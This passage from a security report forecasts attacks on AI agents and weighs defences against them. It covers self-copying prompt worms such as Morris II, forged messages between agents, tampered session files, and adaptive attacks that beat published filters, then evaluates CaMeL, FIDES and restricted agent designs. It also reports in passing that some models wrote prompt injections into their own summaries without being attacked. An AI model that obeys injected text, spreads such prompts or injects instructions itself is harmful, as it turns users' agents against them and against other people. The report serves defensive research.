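In supply-chain substitution, such as dependency confusion, an attacker replaces a component that the victim already trusts. Agents give attackers more components to replace, including tool descriptions, which can steer the model, and skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do. Li and colleagues note that users install skills without any signature to prove where they came from.

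Self-spreading code has the best-studied counterpart in AI systems. In 2024, researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built a self-copying prompt and named it Morris II after the 1988 worm (Elgan, *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), one part of the prompt gets the model to follow its instructions, a second makes the model repeat the whole prompt in its output, and a third does the harm. An email assistant that stores incoming mail and looks up old messages when it writes new ones will find the prompt and send it on. The tests used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five messages the assistant generated compromised a new assistant.

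Morris II is only text, and it spreads because other people's assistants read it. The prototype described in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) instead uses AI to help it spread.

### One agent, worked through

Suppose a company gives an employee an agent that reads and answers mail, keeps notes in memory and exchanges messages with other agents.

| What goes in or out | Assumption | Older pattern | Signal so far |
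|---|---|---|---|
| Text of an email | The agent only reads it | Control and data in one channel | Criminals already try this |
| Saved notes | No stranger has shaped them | Tampering with stored records | Microsoft counted 50 attempts in 60 days |
| Sender's name on a message | That agent sent it | Unverified sender | A forged name passed in one of three products |
| Another agent's request | Its owner wants this done | Confused deputy | Written warnings |
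| An earlier approval | Nothing has changed since | Gap between check and use | 37% of tracked connectors changed in six weeks |
| Description of a tool | It only describes the tool | Supply-chain substitution | Skills install unsigned |
| Time reported by a tool | It is correct | Unverified source | Accepted in 15 runs out of 15 |
| Outgoing mail | It cannot command the next reader | Self-spreading code | Several test worms since 2024 |
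| Timing and length of replies | They reveal nothing | Side channels | A long record in ordinary software |
| The model's own judgement | It sees what a person would see | None | Evasion attacks since 2004 |

Most of these rows lead to old classes of attack, and a forecaster can judge from the tests how near an attack is. For example, when one agent reports to another, the sender's name arrives in the same text as the message, so a message can include a fake name. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Code rewrote such fakes, Google's Gemini CLI marked the report so that it couldn't pass for anything else, and OpenAI's Codex CLI did nothing to distinguish the forged line from a real one. None of the three verified the sender, so the first two depended on recognising the forgery.

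Saved records have a similar weakness. When resuming an old session, all three products loaded a forged entry in the session file as a message from the user, so an attacker who can edit that file does not need prompt injection.

The outgoing mail row has the most signals. In March 2026 *AgentWorm* (2026) described a prompt that spread over several hops between agents in OpenClaw, a widely used system that people run on their own computers. In May *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reported one that spread between different agent systems through files that the agents save and reload. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, had found self-copying prompts in simulated tasks. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) gives the simplest example, an email with instructions to answer only in Spanish and to quote the whole message at the end of the reply. The agent did both, so its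 reply contained the same instructions for the next reader.

According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, OpenAI published the finding because it considered the type of attack new. It isn't a new class by the test used here, since a model that ignored instructions in its mail would not copy them either. Cross also notes that OpenAI's examples show a single agent copying the prompt, with no chain of infections, and that OpenAI saw no effect outside its simulations.

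*Agentic AI Security* suggests that only density is missing, because too few connected agents exist for a worm to spread widely. The essay gives no figure, but the Morris II result allows a rough one. Let *m* be the number of messages an infected agent sends before somebody stops it, *q* the share of recipients whose own agents process mail automatically, and *p* the chance that a message takes over such an agent. Each infected agent then infects, on average,

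*m* × *q* × *p*

others, and the worm grows only if this is more than 1. With *p* at one in five and 20 messages, more than a quarter of recipients must have such agents. Models are also improving. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against GPT-Red, fails one-sixth as often on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. If *p* fell by the same factor, to one in thirty, each infected agent would have to send more than 30 messages even if every recipient had an agent. But these are averages. A company in which every employee has an agent could pass the threshold long before the rest of the world does.

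### The case against analogy

Evasion, in the last row of the table, is the oldest attack on AI, but it has no older pattern. Attackers use altered inputs, known as adversarial examples, and nothing in ordinary software resembles them. A forecaster who knew only the history of software would have had no reason to expect this attack.

The processors that Spectre attacked worked as their designers intended, and the flaw was in the designers' idea of a correct result. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, therefore overstates the distinction when it argues that attacks on learned models are fundamentally different because no programmer made a mistake that someone could patch.

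A better argument is that models are less reliable than processors. Operating systems can rely on a processor that never runs instructions from memory marked as data. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a model trained to treat some text as data does so only with some probability, and they doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on top of such a model. If the model correctly refuses 99% of the time, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through.

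They also observe that agents sometimes need to take direction from what they read. A tool's manual, for example, is supposed to change how the agent behaves. The closest older problem is software that loads new code while running. Such software is still hard to secure, so the analogy holds but offers no remedy.

OpenAI prefers to compare an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the employer limits what any one worker can give away. A forecaster using this comparison would study the history of fraud, and it would have been the better guide to jailbreaks.

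Some failures fit neither comparison. Willison relays OpenAI's report that some of its models in training had written prompt injections into their own summaries of earlier work, though nobody had attacked them. This resembles the crashes that came before format string attacks, and the obvious next question is whether a stranger's input could trigger it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses eleven real attacks on agents and concludes that established principles of systems security could have prevented them. This is good evidence about the software around a model, but weaker evidence about predicting attacks, because the researchers chose the eleven cases and already knew how each attack worked.

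Of the seven recorded classes of attack on AI, prompt injection and backdoored models closely resemble older attacks on software. Evasion, poisoning, training-data leaks, model extraction and jailbreaks do not, though one or two of these are debatable. If the next class comes from the same mix, analogy with software has roughly a two-in-seven chance of pointing to it. That accounts for only about 8 of the 27 percentage points forecast for 2027.

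### How earlier forecasts did

In January 2018 the security writer Bruce Schneier correctly predicted more flaws like Spectre and Meltdown. That November, in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, Schneier (2018) reported seven new ones, in addition to several variants from earlier in the year. But he had also predicted that later flaws would be worse, would let attackers alter or delete data, and would force people to throw their devices away. He set no deadline, so these predictions could never be proven wrong.

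Two years later Schneier, in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, predicted that most attacks on AI systems would go through the ordinary software around the model. This is plausible for break-ins but doubtful for attacks on agents. Nobody has published a count that settles it, and any count would depend on whether prompt injection is classed as an attack on the model, as it is in this report, or on the product that passed it untrusted text.

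Comiter made several claims in August 2019, and they did not fare equally well:

- Attacks on learned models would have no technical fix for the foreseeable future. This is a hit so far, since evasion and poisoning still have no class-level defence. OpenAI has been just as gloomy about a later class, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.
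- Content filters would be a target. This is a hit that deserves little credit, because spammers had been evading learned filters since about 2005.
- Terrorists could cause crashes by putting tape on stop signs, a danger the report called "already here". The record of known attacks contains no such case seven years later, so this is a miss.
- Attackers could plant backdoors by poisoning data. Researchers have done this many times, but the report did not say who would do it in earnest, or when, so it is too vague to score.

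The Morris II demonstration implied a forecast that prompts could spread between agents in real products. Tests in 2026 showed that this was feasible. No outbreak has followed, but the forecast had no end date. *Agentic AI Security* predicts that agents will repeat the history of early computing, only faster. That prediction can't be scored because it includes no odds or dates.

That makes four hits, one miss and four or five claims that nobody can score. Calling this a good record would be generous, because all the hits extended something that researchers or spammers had already done, and neither Comiter nor Schneier described prompt injection. Comiter's category of "input attacks" includes it in hindsight, but the category is broad enough to include almost anything.

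### A watch list

These forecasts are judgements, and others could reasonably halve or double most of them using the same evidence. The first five concern known classes. All count only events after 31 December 2026, and three named researchers should judge them, as for the forecast of a new class.

| Assumption that breaks | What would count | Chance | Deadline | Early signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
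| A connector is still the one the user approved | An altered connector or skill takes data from ten or more organisations | 45% | End of 2027 | Connectors gain powerful tools without fresh approval |
| A message comes from the agent it names | A forged message between agents causes a confirmed loss | 20% | End of 2027 | Makers start to sign messages between agents |
| Outgoing text cannot command the next agent | A self-copying prompt infects agents of ten or more unconnected owners, outside a test | 15% | End of 2027 | A small outbreak inside one company |
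| The time a tool reports is correct | A maker confirms that a false time made its agent break a rule | 15% | End of 2027 | More scheduled agents with no clock of their own |
| Timing and length of replies reveal nothing | A confirmed theft of a real customer's secrets | 3% | End of 2028 | Free tools that automate the measurement |
| Text without an order cannot change an agent's habits | A demonstration that judges accept as a new class | 3% | End of 2027 | A habit passes between models through reading alone |
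| Something not listed here | Any other new class | 24% | End of 2027 | Faults that no known class explains |

The altered connector gets the highest figure because criminals already substitute ordinary software packages and would need no new technique. Side channels get a low figure because anybody who wants a customer's secrets has easier ways to steal them.

The worm was the hardest attack to judge. In August 2026, Miessler wrote in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that the first big AI hack could be a worm. In that scenario, attackers collect addresses and wait until late 2026 or early 2027, when most of their targets will have AI reading their mail. The scenario is coherent, and the test worms support it. But criminals took more than three years to adopt ordinary prompt injection, and the newest models resist it better. An outbreak inside one company would justify raising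 the 15% estimate to perhaps 40%, because it would show that a worm can cross the threshold in real products.

The sixth entry comes from the partial result that lists of numbers can pass on a habit to a model trained on them. If a model could pick up a habit just by reading such text, without being trained on it, keeping instructions apart from data would not help. Nobody has shown this, and judges might decide it is only a form of evasion.

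The seventh entry is eight times as likely as the sixth. If a new class of attack appeared, a defender who had prepared only for the named attacks would probably not be ready for it.

### What expert surveys add

The watch list doesn't include estimates of how much damage each attack would do. Surveys of experts cover damage, but not for each class of attack. The largest recent one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revised their answers, over three rounds.

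The experts rated 24 risks for the five years to late 2030. They put the average chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, from weapons and cyberattacks that use AI at 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 28%. The figure fell to 12% if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The experts rated security vulnerabilities in AI systems separately. Even with those efforts, the estimate for every risk was at least 5%.

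Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of belief, which nobody has calibrated against real events. Each expert rated severity only for risks in their own field, and people who study a danger may overrate it. Forecasting tournaments have given much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but those were for a much worse event, such as 800 million deaths.

None of this can confirm or refute an entry on the watch list. A new class of attack could be almost harmless at first, as prompt injection was, and an old class could still cause a catastrophe. The method would transfer better than the numbers. A panel of security researchers could give each assumption in the table a probability, read one another's reasons and revise. Their figures would probably be better than those above, and each could be scored on a set date.

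## Which defences ended whole classes in ordinary software

A defender who can't predict the next attack can still choose defences that would stop it. Some defences remove the condition that makes an attack possible. Others make flaws harder to exploit, detect known instances, or limit the damage from a successful attack. Only removing the condition or limiting the damage can cover every instance of a class, including unknown ones, and both approaches have a mixed record.

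### Moving control out of the attacker's reach

In the American long-distance telephone network of the 1950s, exchanges controlled each other with tones sent down the same line as the callers' voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz told the distant exchange that the line was idle. A caller who played it during a free call could make that exchange drop the call, and could then play other tones to place a new one without paying. From about 1960, hobbyists built "blue boxes" that produced the tones.

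AT&T, which ran most of the phone network, monitored lines for suspicious tones and caught some blue box users. In 1976 it began moving the control signals to separate data links that callers couldn't reach. On converted lines, this stopped every blue box, including designs nobody had built yet. The defence lag was about 16 years, and the last American lines that responded to the tones remained until 2006.

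The new links were also vulnerable, because exchanges accepted any message that arrived over them. That was reasonable while a few large companies owned all the exchanges. By 2014 many more companies had access, and researchers showed that anyone with a connection could track phones and intercept calls. An exchange that verified the sender of every command would have resisted both this attack and the blue box, so the two attacks arguably count as one class under the counting rule. If so, AT&T closed the main route for this class of attack but did not end the class.

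Parameterised queries separate control from data inside a database, because the user's text can only fill a blank in the query. Yet they have not ended SQL injection as a class, and CIRCL lists tens of thousands of these flaws. That total grows with the number of programs, so it doesn't show that the average site is as vulnerable as it was in 1998. AT&T could convert its own network, but a database maker could only offer the safer method and hope that programmers used it for every query.

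### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language stops a program from writing outside the memory set aside for its data. Java does this with checks while the program runs. Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software, also refuses to compile many unsafe programs.

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, put the share below 20% for 2025.

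A share can fall because other flaws become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory-safety flaws in Android for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had counted by September. If the counts and shares cover the same reports, Android's other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114 over those years. If memory-safety flaws had stayed at 223, their share would still have been 66% in 2024, so most of the fall in share came from the drop in memory-safety flaws.

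Google did not rewrite the old code, and most of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Writing only new code safely was enough because people keep finding and fixing the flaws in old code. If a flaw lasts *m* years on average and is equally likely to be found at any time, the share still there after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/*m*)

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as in Google's simulation, 67 of every 100 remain after one year, 45 after two and 14 after five. If they last four years, the average that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, 29 remain after five years. Under either figure, most of the flaws in a growing program are in recent code, so a team that writes its new code safely stops adding flaws where most of them occur. In Google's simulation, the number of flaws fell even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

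The actual decline, from 223 to 36 in five years, was about 31% a year. That is close to the 33% the formula would give if Google had stopped writing unsafe code altogether in 2019, which it had not. Google suggests that its parallel work on making old code safer may explain why the decline was so fast.

The argument that old code is safer depends on how people searched for flaws in the past. If AI search turns up many very old flaws in Android, as it did in OpenSSL, the yearly count could rise again for a while. That would mean old code seemed safer partly because of where people had looked.

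Rust has done well so far. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines in its C and C++. One flaw is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even five would make it only one per million lines. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that can't plausibly explain a thousandfold difference.

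The one flaw was a buffer overflow in an image library, which Google caught before release. Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe" when they need direct control of memory, and about 4% of Android's Rust is in such blocks. Rust's standard library contains them too. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an open project to prove that library correct. The project had verified 989 of roughly 34,000 functions against formal descriptions of what they should do.

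### Making flaws harder to exploit

Hardening leaves the overflow in the program but is meant to make it useless to an attacker. *Evolution of Memory Vulnerabilities (part 1)*, a 2016 blog post, describes two such measures and says both treat symptoms. One is non-executable memory, which Solar Designer's patch brought to the Linux stack. The other is the stack canary, a secret value that the program puts next to each return address and checks before returning. An overflow that runs up to the address overwrites the canary first, so the check fails and the program stops. A third measure, address randomisation, loads code at an unpredictable place in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which address to make the program jump to.

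| Measure | First release | Held for | What replaced the blocked attack | What attackers still need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | April 1997 | 4 months | Code reuse | The location of useful code already in the program |
| Stack canaries | December 1997 | 21 months | Writes that skip the canary | A more precise flaw, or the canary's value |
| Address randomisation | 2001 | 3 years | Guessing, then leaked addresses | Usually a second flaw |

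The 21 months counted for the canary end in September 1999 with the format string attack, which can write to a chosen place in memory and so change a return address without touching the canary. The canary never protected against heap overflows, which appeared in public in 1998. Some servers restart with the same canary after every crash, so an attacker can work out its value one byte at a time. Finding four random bytes this way takes at most 1,024 guesses instead of more than four billion.

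The protection randomisation gives depends on the number of possible positions in memory. On 32-bit Linux there were about 65,000, and in 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues found the right one by trial and error in less than four minutes on average. On 64-bit Linux there are about 268 million. The same attack would take around ten days and crash the server at almost every attempt, so somebody would probably notice. Attackers turned instead to flaws that reveal an address.

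These times run from a measure's first release to the first public way around it, so they understate how effective all three measures were. Few machines had non-executable memory in 1997, and for years most attackers could ignore both the patch and the published way around it. The measures also work better together. Code reuse gets past non-executable memory, but it depends on knowing addresses that randomisation hides.

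Hardening can still help, as the flaw in Android's image library shows. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no program may touch. The overflow would have hit a guard page and crashed the program, so Google judged that nobody could have exploited the flaw. The crash also helped engineers find it.

AI weakens some hardening measures more than others. Some measures mainly force the attacker to do skilled work, such as code reuse, and AI is quickly making that work easier, as Calif's Java exploit showed. Even a more skilful attacker still has to meet the demands of a measure that requires a hundred million guesses or a second flaw, though AI search helps with finding the flaw.

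### Detecting one instance at a time

Scanners, fuzzers, filters for known attacks and ordinary patches all deal with individual flaws. They did not end any of the classes in the dated table, despite the patches for the 1988 worm and years of fuzzing.

AI has made detection much more productive, but people still have to review what it finds. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning important software projects produced more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the scanning stopped.

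Detection still matters for the other defences. Android's old code became safer only because people kept finding and repairing its flaws.

### Limiting the damage

A database can give a website an account that can only read the list of products. SQL injection still works on that site, but the attacker can't delete orders or read passwords, whatever text they inject. This limit also applies to injection flaws nobody has found yet. It protects less than removing the flaws would, because the account needs some rights to be useful and an attacker gets all of them.

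KAISER, a Linux patch that hid the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, is the best example of a damage-limiting defence that stopped an attack its designers didn't know about. They wanted only to protect the kernel's memory layout, but the patch also stopped Meltdown, because a program can't read memory it can no longer reach. It didn't stop Spectre, in which the victim's own program does the reading. The patch slowed computers down, which is one reason nobody had hidden the kernel's memory sooner.

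### Why a fix can exist while the class survives

The defence lag is the time until a defence exists, excluding the time people then take to adopt it. For some classes, the lag also depends on whose software needs protecting.

| Class | Class-level defence | Defence lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone tones | Separate signalling links, 1976 | About 16 years |
| SQL injection | Parameterised queries, by 1998 | Zero or less; about 6 years for PHP with MySQL |
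| Buffer overflow | Languages that check every write | Zero or less for most programs; 27 years for low-level ones |
| Format strings | A change to Windows, 2010 | About 11 years, on Windows |
| Code reuse | Processors that keep a protected copy of return addresses, 2020 | About 23 years, and only for return addresses |
| Speculative execution | None for the whole class | More than 8 years so far |

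Languages that check every write are older than the 1988 worm. But operating systems needed C's speed and its direct control of memory, and Rust, which offers both, reached its first stable version only in 2015. (The dates for telephones, address randomisation, Rust, PHP and the 2020 processors come from the usual accounts and still need checking against original documents.)

SQL injection had the shortest lag but has one of the worst records since, largely because of unsafe defaults. For years, the standard MySQL interface in PHP, the most popular language for websites, could send a query only as a single string. PHP gained parameterised queries for MySQL in 2004 but kept the old interface until 2015, so programmers who copied old tutorials could use the unsafe version without realising they had a choice. Parameters can also hold only values, not column names, so a programmer who lets visitors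 choose how to sort a table may go back to pasting text into the query.

Google makes the safe method the default by building it into the languages, libraries and checking tools that its programmers have to use, so that the unsafe version is hard to write by accident. Google says this has been remarkably successful against both cross-site scripting and memory errors. The approach suits a company that can set rules for its own programmers better than the web at large.

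Legacy code that nobody maintains is the next obstacle. Flaws in Android's old code became rarer because Google had people to repair them, but an online shop whose developer left in 2009 has nobody to do that, so its flaws remain. Hardware protections take even longer to spread, because building them into new processors doesn't protect the old ones.

The adoption of a defence has often depended on how much work it takes, and newer evidence on this favours Rust. Vander Stoep reports that Google's engineers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review. The comparison uses changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, so it is fairly convincing for new code at Google. It doesn't cover the work of rewriting decades of existing C.

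### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the owner of an old C program could either rewrite it or keep repairing it. A third option, formal verification, means proving mathematically that a program can't misbehave in some stated way, but it was far too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives 20 person-years as the effort of verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel.

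Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass a fuzzer's input to a library. A fuzzer tries as many inputs as it has time for, but Claude had to prove that the test program would finish normally on every input up to a certain size.

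The proof checker Rocq verified each step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning or read the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text.

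According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 MB. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks when a program runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, under a mathematical model of Linux. They don't cover parts of a library that the tests never call, or programs that do several things at once, and some targets remained unproved.

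Most people also run these libraries on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the first published proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, with the usual Linux C library. A routine that compares two pieces of text shows the difficulty: the version in the RISC-V work's simpler C library compiles to 14 instructions with 4 jumps, while the x86 version has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The project took about six weeks to reach its first result, which assumes one particular model of processor and allows for a crash during startup.

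Proofs now take much less work, but the reduction is hard to state as a ratio. EconoTimes reports that the work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks, but the seL4 proof established that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. People also still have work to do. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents needed 1,595 sessions on one decoding function of a compression library, and that people kept control of what the proofs had to show.

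That control matters because, as *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out, a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. A website open to SQL injection doesn't crash when someone attacks it, so a proof that it never crashes would be true but wouldn't help. In 2017, a proof could have shown a program to be safe while the chip running it leaked secrets to a Spectre attack, because everyone's model of a processor left out the traces in the cache.

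For memory errors in old C code, though, someone has already written down the broken assumption, and the fuzz tests supply many of the specifications. AI-written proofs could cut the cost of removal most for these errors. An owner could keep the old program, fix the errors found while attempting the proof, and update the proof after each change. If the cost keeps falling, the defence lag for existing C programs, now 38 years, may finally end.

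## Which defences for models and agents hold against a whole class

In December 2025 David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. A model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text are only attempts to add one. On this view, developers should assume that some risk will remain, limit what the model can do, and keep models out of systems where that risk is unacceptable.

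But a developer can enforce the boundary outside the model. An agent's tools run only through ordinary software, which can refuse a payment whatever the model has read. David C also recommends such safeguards, so the disagreement is mostly about how much they can guarantee.

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a short proof that the model alone can't provide a guarantee. Suppose two documents request a payment in the same words, but a colleague who may order payments wrote one and a stranger wrote the other. A defence that uses only the text and the user's request must allow both payments or refuse both. Telling them apart requires a record of who wrote each document, which only the surrounding system can supply. The proof concerns the worst case, though, and a model that almost never failed might still be good enough.

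### Filters and training

Developers have tried four main ways to make a model resist injected text. They word the prompt more carefully, for example by marking the untrusted part. They train the model on examples of attacks. They add a filter, usually a smaller model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Or they run a hidden test, such as asking the model to repeat a secret word and checking whether the text stopped it from doing so.

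*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences of these kinds, two of them aimed mainly at jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used automated attackers that revised their attempts after seeing the results, and ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

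| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful prompts | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

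MetaSecAlign let through 2% of fixed attacks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1%. In a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded every time.

The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests and the underlying models differed. Few real attackers can make so many attempts, and Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attacks. But much weaker attackers often succeed too. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that had a small budget and learned only whether each attempt had worked. On one small model, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of this attacker's. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user had left the choice of action to the text, as in "do what this email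 asks".

Newer models are much harder to attack with prompt injection. Willison describes in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* a challenge in which 2,000 people failed in all 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that less than 1% of the attacks from a public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

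Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger automated attacker, and it still succeeded reliably. Every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. Their test counted any action the user hadn't asked for as a success, even a harmless one, and they had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a real theft would succeed, but they are a good reason not to treat a low score against today's attackers as a forecast.

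Attackers also succeed more often when they can retry. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets seem to resist however often the attacker tries. A 63% success rate is still far too high for an agent that handles money.

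### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to resist prompt injection. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. A planning model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
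2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The planning model sees neither.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the email, and it tags anything computed from the address in the same way.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and this address isn't one, it asks the user.

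An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program before anything read the email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the instruction can only change the value of a variable. That is still dangerous if the variable is the address a confidential document will be sent to. Willison's earlier design, which used two models and no tags, had this weakness.

CaMeL's check doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so new wording doesn't help the attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives this as the reason to expect the check to withstand new injection tactics. But the guarantee holds only if the user's request is clean, the interpreter has no bugs and the policies are sensible. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request exposes the planning model to it.

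Asking the user to approve actions is a weak last resort. Willison reports that Anthropic inserted a clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published the figure to promote an automatic alternative, which is a reason for some caution, but people do tire of approving things.

Researchers have since extended the design. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model writes every branch of the plan before another model looks at the screen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to groups of agents.

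### Labelling what the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels all the agent's data by whether it is trustworthy and who may read it. Anything made from several pieces of data takes the strictest of their labels. Once the planning model has read an untrusted email, FIDES treats the model's later decisions as untrusted and refuses actions such as payments.

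That rule would stop much useful work if applied strictly. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a second model answer a question about it. If the planning model needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, the system can limit the answer to yes or no, which gives an attacker little room to inject anything.

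Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. An ordinary agent without checks fell for 152 attacks. With checks, neither that agent nor FIDES fell for any, not counting a few cases that the benchmark misjudged or the policies allowed. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed when there were no attacks, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

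| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. But it completes only 50% on average, compared with 84% when there are no checks. A stronger reasoning model recovered some of that loss, raising the travel score from 41% to 68%.

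Their result of zero is also partly due to how they labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data has no list of the attacks it will face, and any field it wrongly marks as trusted is open to attack.

CaMeL appears to reduce task completion less, judging by published figures. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and processes nearly three times as much text. But when Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, switching on its policies cut completion from 66.7% to 37.5%. The test had only 16 tasks, so the margins of error exceed 20 points. Still, a large drop would be expected in banking. Costa and colleagues found that in 44% of banking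 tasks, the right next step depends on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of office tasks.

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. For example, a program might set a flag to "yes" and change it to "no" only if the user's balance is low. CaMeL tags the flag as secret only when the program changes it, so an unchanged "yes" counts as public even though it reveals that the balance is not low. CaMeL also restarts a blocked program from outside the part it tracks, so repeated runs can leak a secret one bit at a time.

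### Agents that can do less

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with today's kind of model. They propose six designs for narrower agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

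| Design | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list and never sees the results | Cause a wrong pick |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything | Change what a call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get one document wrongly marked |
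| Two models | The planning model handles untrusted values only by name | Supply a false value |
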